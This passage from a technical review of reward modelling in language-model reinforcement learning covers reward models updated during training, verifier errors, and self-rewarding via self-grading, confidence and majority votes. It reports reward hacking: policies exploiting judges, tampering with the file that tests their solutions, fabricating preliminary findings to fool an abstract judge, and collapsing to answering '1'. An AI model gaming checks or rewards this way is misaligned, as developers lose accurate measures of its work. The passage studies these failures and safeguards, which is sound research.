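| Rubric | InfoBench | FollowBench (all constraints met) | Arena-Hard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 81.2 | 62.8 | 2.0 |
| Repairs only, without reference answers | 77.4 | 59.3 | 4.4 |
| Repairs only, with reference answers | 82.9 | 64.4 | 5.3 |
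| Repairs and sharper criteria (full CARE) | 83.9 | 68.5 | 10.7 |

Repairs made without reference answers did worse than a fixed rubric on two of the three benchmarks. In a separate check, people agreed with 99.1% of the model's decisions about exploits when it had reference answers, but with only 67.1% when it didn't. Wrong decisions are especially harmful because a mistaken prohibition gives good answers a reward of zero.

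The benefit of updating also grew over time. With a fixed rubric, the policy's win rate against GPT-4.1's answers peaked around step 100 and then declined. With CARE, the win rate was still rising late in training and ended at 47% after 300 steps.

### Updating on the reward model's own rankings

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which updates the reward model during training without any outside signal. The reward model scores a group of answers to the same prompt, then trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as if a person had preferred the former. It also receives the policy's hidden states, the internal activity produced while processing the answer. R2M limits computation by updating only the small parts of the reward model that combine this information and output a score.

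Such updates can't reliably correct an overrated answer. In the example with A, B and C, the reward model gives C the highest score and B the lowest, although B is better than C. The update would label C as the preferred answer and widen the gap between their scores. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest makes labels more reliable on average, because large differences in score are more often right than small ones. But if the policy has found an exploit, the highest-scoring answer is probably the one that uses it.

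R2M nevertheless raised win rates on both tasks. On summaries, the win rate was 75.3% with a fixed reward model and 81.6% with R2M. It was 66.9% when the researchers updated only the scoring layer and left out the hidden states. In dialogue, the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter policy, corrected for length, was 28.4% with the fixed reward model, 31.0% with updates to the scoring layer and 34.5% with R2M. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered R2M's win rate to 25.4%, so the hidden states must contain useful information.

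R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%, so a reward model that is already mostly right can improve without new labels. Neither accuracy nor a final win rate directly tests whether R2M would remove an exploit once the policy had found one.

### Errors in the outside signal

A policy can also learn to exploit the signal that corrects the reward model. In Cooper, if Math-Verify accepts a wrong answer, that answer can become a positive example for training the reward model, which then learns to reward whatever made the answer acceptable.

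This risk is greater on hard problems. In a test where half the answers were correct, Math-Verify accepted 63% of the correct answers and 2.7% of the wrong ones, so 96% of the answers it accepted were correct. If these acceptance rates stay the same but only 10% of a policy's answers are correct, Math-Verify will accept about 63 correct answers and 25 wrong ones out of every 1,000, so only 72% of the answers it accepts will be correct. Optimisation could lower this share further by making the wrong answers that Math-Verify accepts more common.

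Human comparisons have the same weakness. If wrong answers persuade the labellers, each update will train the reward model to favour such answers, and more frequent updates won't help.

A signal works better against an exploit that it covers. In one task, the policy had to combine numbers to reach a target, and it could edit the file that tested its solution. Bou and colleagues saw little of this tampering under RAL. The judge's input included whether each answer had changed the test file, and none of the reference answers had, so tampering would have made the policy's answers easy to tell apart from them.

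### Keeping the two networks in balance

Updates also change the reward while the policy is learning from it. In RAL's most difficult task, writing abstracts for grant proposals, the judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered. The policy found features that fooled the judge, the judge learned to recognise them, and the policy then had to find others. The policy's ability to fool independent evaluators also fluctuated during training.

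A judge that learns too fast can also score every answer close to zero, so that the rewards barely differ. GRPO makes this harder to notice because it divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. With two answers per group, rewards of 0.001 and 0.002 therefore produce the same update as rewards of 0.1 and 0.2, even though the smaller difference may be meaningless.

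Both GAPT and RAL respond by sometimes pausing the updates. RAL skips an update when the judge has recently been too accurate (above 90% in multiplication, for example), but limits how many it can skip in a row. GAPT has no such limit in its second phase, so if the policy finds an exploit that keeps the average reward just below the threshold, the discriminator will never learn to penalise it. Pausing makes training more stable but brings back some of the risk of a fixed reward model.

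If the judge trains only on the policy's latest answers, it may also stop recognising an old exploit, and the policy can return to it. For the grant abstracts, Bou and colleagues therefore mixed older answers into the judge's training data, and the judge remained good at recognising them. They also calculated rewards with a slowly changing average of the judge's weights, so that a single update couldn't change the reward too much.

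The amount of extra computation varies widely. Training with *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* took 19 hours, compared with 16 for ordinary reinforcement learning, but only because the researchers limited the discriminator to 128 tokens per judgement. Without the limit, training took 43 hours and accuracy was no higher. RAL can need a judge much larger than the policy. For the grant abstracts, Bou and colleagues used a 235-billion-parameter judge to train a 32-billion-parameter policy. A developer can discard the judge after training, however.

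### When the reward measures likeness

A discriminator that compares the policy's output with examples rewards similarity to the examples rather than quality. In multiplication the two are nearly the same, because an answer that matches the reference is correct, but in music they can conflict. When the researchers doubled the weight of GAPT's discriminator, the harmony score fell from 0.497 to 0.456 and the chords became slightly less varied.

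The problem is clearest in the grant abstracts. The policy wrote an abstract from the title of a real proposal to the US National Institutes of Health. Evaluators who had or were working towards a biomedical PhD then saw it next to the real abstract and tried to pick out the generated one. They were wrong 55% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They were wrong 44% of the time for the policy's abstracts before RAL training, and between 21% and 37% of the time for those of three leading commercial models.

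This is a success if the goal is only to resemble real abstracts. However, Bou and colleagues report that the policy's later abstracts included hypotheses based on supposed preliminary findings, which the policy must have invented because it was given only the title. Real abstracts often describe such findings, so inventing them makes an abstract look more real, and a judge that sees only the title and abstract can't check them. The researchers suggest giving real results to both the policy and the judge, so that the judge could learn to recognise abstracts that don't match the results.

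## What happens when a language model supplies its own reward?

A language model can supply its own reward by grading its answers, measuring its confidence in them, or checking whether they agree with its other answers to the same question. Training on these rewards often improves a model quickly, sometimes almost as much as training on known solutions. In most long runs, accuracy then falls, because a model can raise these rewards by becoming more confident or consistent without becoming more accurate.

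### Grading its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model, Llama 2 70B, both to answer prompts and to grade the answers. The grading instructions list five criteria, including relevance and clarity, each worth one point. For each prompt, the model writes four answers and grades each one three times. The reward is the average grade:

r(y) = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3, where each grade s is between 0 and 5

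The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, and DPO trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. The new model then writes and grades the answers for the next round.

The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.94% to 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. Some of this gain may come from style, since GPT-4 judges tend to favour formatted answers. Two rounds are also too few to show what long training would do. The method also used outside signals. The model first trained on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. Another company's model, Claude 2, helped decide when to stop each round.

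Self-grading did not help with mathematics or logical reasoning, probably in part because a model that can't solve a problem will often fail to recognise which of its answers is right. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model's skill at judging answers closely follows its skill at solving problems, especially in maths and code. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a follow-up in which the model also judges its own judgements, but notes that existing self-rewarding methods still do poorly in maths.

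### Rewarding confidence

A model's confidence is easy to compute because the model already outputs a probability for every possible next token. In the table, p is the model's distribution over next tokens, U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and T is the number of tokens in the answer.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Average of KL(U ‖ p) over the answer's tokens |
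| Token-level entropy | Average of Σ p · log p over the answer's tokens |
| Trajectory-level entropy | log π(y) / T |

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens. If the model gives each a 50% probability, self-certainty is 0. It rises to 0.51 when the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and to 1.61 when they are 99% and 1%. These values are the same whichever token is correct.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 7,500 maths problems with self-certainty as the only reward. Their method, Intuitor, raised accuracy on the MATH500 test from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for training on the known answers. It also raised accuracy on a programming test from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on the known maths answers lowered it to 8.5%.

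*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same reward and training problems but tracked accuracy step by step. The table shows MATH500 accuracy in percent.

| Training steps | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

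The ordinary base model improved for about 20 steps and then got worse than it was at the start. The instruction-tuned version declined from the beginning. Only the model with extensive maths training kept improving. Training of Qwen2.5-3B collapsed within 40 steps with the two entropy rewards.

The base model's early gain came entirely from formatting. An answer counted as correct only if the model put it in a box, as instructed. Over the first 20 steps, the number of right answers, boxed or not, went from 291 to 289, while the number of right answers in the correct format rose from 260 to 288. By step 40, only 261 answers were right. (The paper prints 235 for this total, but its individual counts add up to 261.)

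Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute both the gain and the decline to the model's reduced use of words such as "but" and "wait", which tend to come at points of high uncertainty. At first, the change keeps the model from running out of space while second-guessing a correct answer. Later, the model commits to its first idea without checking it.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Majority voting works for questions with a short final answer. The model answers each question n times, and the reward for an answer y is

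r(y) = 1 if y's final answer is the most common of the n, and 0 otherwise

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, apply the formula for the best policy π* to this reward. If a share p of the samples give the most common answer, optimising fully against that vote raises the share to

p* = p · e^(1/β) / ( p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

Suppose 60% of a model's samples give one answer, 40% give another, and one of the two is right. With β = 1, the first round of optimisation raises the majority answer's share to 80%. The table shows further rounds, each with a new vote and the latest model as the reference policy.

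| Rounds | Share of the majority answer | Accuracy if the majority is right | Accuracy if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 97% | 97% | 3% |

The reward rises identically in both cases. A KL penalty towards the original model would hold the majority answer's share at 80% if β is 1, but at β = 0.1 the share would exceed 99.99%. A wrong majority could also be overturned by chance, since the right answer would at first win a vote among 32 samples outright about 9% of the time. But this becomes less likely each time the wrong answer gains share.

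He and colleagues prove that the share converges to 100% if the same answer keeps winning, and *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. He and colleagues also saw this pattern when they trained a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. On 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in the answer it was already most likely to give, whether or not that answer was right.

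Majority voting can nevertheless raise overall accuracy. Suppose a model faces 100 questions like the one above, and the majority is right on 70 of them. Its average accuracy starts at 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. If training affects each question separately, accuracy rises to 70%, because the model ends up always right on 70 questions and always wrong on 30. The right answer can also win the vote with less than half the samples, for example with 30% if the wrong samples are scattered over many different answers.

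### When other questions correct a wrong vote

In real training, an update on one question can change the model's answers to others, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base with majority voting for 20 steps. Before training, the majority was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, which were not in the training data. Afterwards it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as drawing new samples would have changed by chance.

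To explain this, Wilson and colleagues measured how each question would change the model's parameters. With 64 or more questions per update, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong votes on different questions moved the parameters in unrelated directions, so their effects mostly cancelled out, while rewards for correct answers shared a direction and added up. On five models, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within measurement error.

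Errors that follow a pattern don't cancel out when updates are averaged. When the researchers flipped 20% of the true labels at random, the average update kept its direction, with a cosine of about 1 between the original and new directions. The cosine fell to 0.29 when they flipped the same share according to answer length. Self-reward therefore has to entrench an error if the model trains only on the question where the error occurs, or if the same kind of error wins the vote on many questions. If wrong votes are unrelated and the training questions are varied, other questions can correct some of them.

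However, these runs were short, and true answers still gave better results. Before training, the majority answer was right on 74.7% of MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps, this rose to 77.2% when majority voting supplied the reward and 84.5% when true answers did. The errors also accumulated slightly faster over successive steps than unrelated errors would.

### From early gains to collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran majority voting for much longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 samples per problem and tested it on other competition problems. Its accuracy peaked at about twice the starting level. On two of the three training sets, this roughly matched training on true answers.

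The third set, DAPO, has about 17,400 harder problems. At first, accuracy rose as fast as it did in training on true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. As accuracy fell, the reward and the KL divergence jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with "1", surrounded by random text. This policy maximizes the reward because its answers always agree with each other.

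The same policy would fail in IRRL, because the discriminator can't tell labels apart if the agent behaves identically for all of them. IRRL also has known labels, which correct the discriminator's wrong guesses. In majority voting, the vote is the label, so a wrong vote counts as correct. The reward changes as the model changes, as in IRRL, but the model gets no new information about the right answer.

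He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards, tuning the settings for each reward separately. Under nearly all settings, accuracy rose and then fell, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Accuracy declined most slowly with self-certainty and majority voting.

The other rewards led to recognisable exploits. One reward was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. The entropy rewards are averages over tokens, which a model can raise by adding predictable text, and models trained on them repeated themselves.

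The timing of the collapse depended strongly on the model. With majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. But a version of the Qwen model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning did not collapse during the run, so the evidence doesn't show that every model will collapse within a practical amount of training.

### Do the safeguards work?

Defenders of self-reward can accept that it adds no information about right answers, because they argue that it brings out ability the model already has but uses unreliably. The results of Wilson and colleagues support this argument. Training with majority-vote rewards raised the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points, but raised the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers by only 2.6. Training with rewards based on true answers raised them by 26.2 and 9.9 points. The model's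 own votes mostly taught it to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting. This is useful because generating one answer takes much less compute than generating 64.

Early stopping can keep this gain if the developer knows the answers to a few problems. In the DAPO experiment, Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the problems, about 170, with their true answers. Stopping training when accuracy on these problems peaked gave nearly the best accuracy on the other tests too. This is good evidence, but only for one model and dataset.

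A developer can also take the votes from a copy of the model that doesn't change. Answering "1" to everything then no longer raises the reward, because the labels don't follow the policy. When Shafayat and colleagues computed all the votes from the original model before training, the run was stable and about as accurate as one with updated votes. In Wilson and colleagues' setup, however, votes from a frozen model were nearly as accurate as current ones but moved the policy much less toward true answers. In both cases, the frozen model's errors remain. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes intermediate methods, including a slowly updated teacher and a system that intervenes when right answers start to disappear from the vote. It concludes that these methods reduce the tendency to confirm errors, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

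The choice of questions also affects whether training collapses. Shafayat and colleagues avoided collapse over three passes through the easiest third of DAPO. A developer can select such questions without labels by keeping those with the clearest majority answers. But the reward quickly approached its maximum, so the model may have had little left to gain by exploiting it. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse in 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more problems did collapse. Accuracy on other tests improved even when they chose 32 problems on which nearly every majority answer was wrong. They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. Self-reward may therefore be safest for adapting a model to a small set of questions.

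Self-grading is also more promising when checking an answer is easier than finding one. He et al. had a model check its own solutions to a puzzle that requires combining numbers to reach a target. The checks became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, but then recovered, and the true accuracy of the solutions kept rising. An instruction-tuned model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base model of the same size succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, so the method depends on how well the model follows the checking instructions.

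Occasional outside checks during training are the least tested safeguard. Shafayat and colleagues leave for future work the idea of mixing correct answers into the training. The closest evidence comes from Wang, Du and colleagues, whose audit experiment found that occasional checks reduced exploitation. But they used a fixed reward model, whose errors don't grow as the policy changes. A self-rewarding model might need more frequent checks, because its votes can go from mostly right to useless within a few hundred steps.
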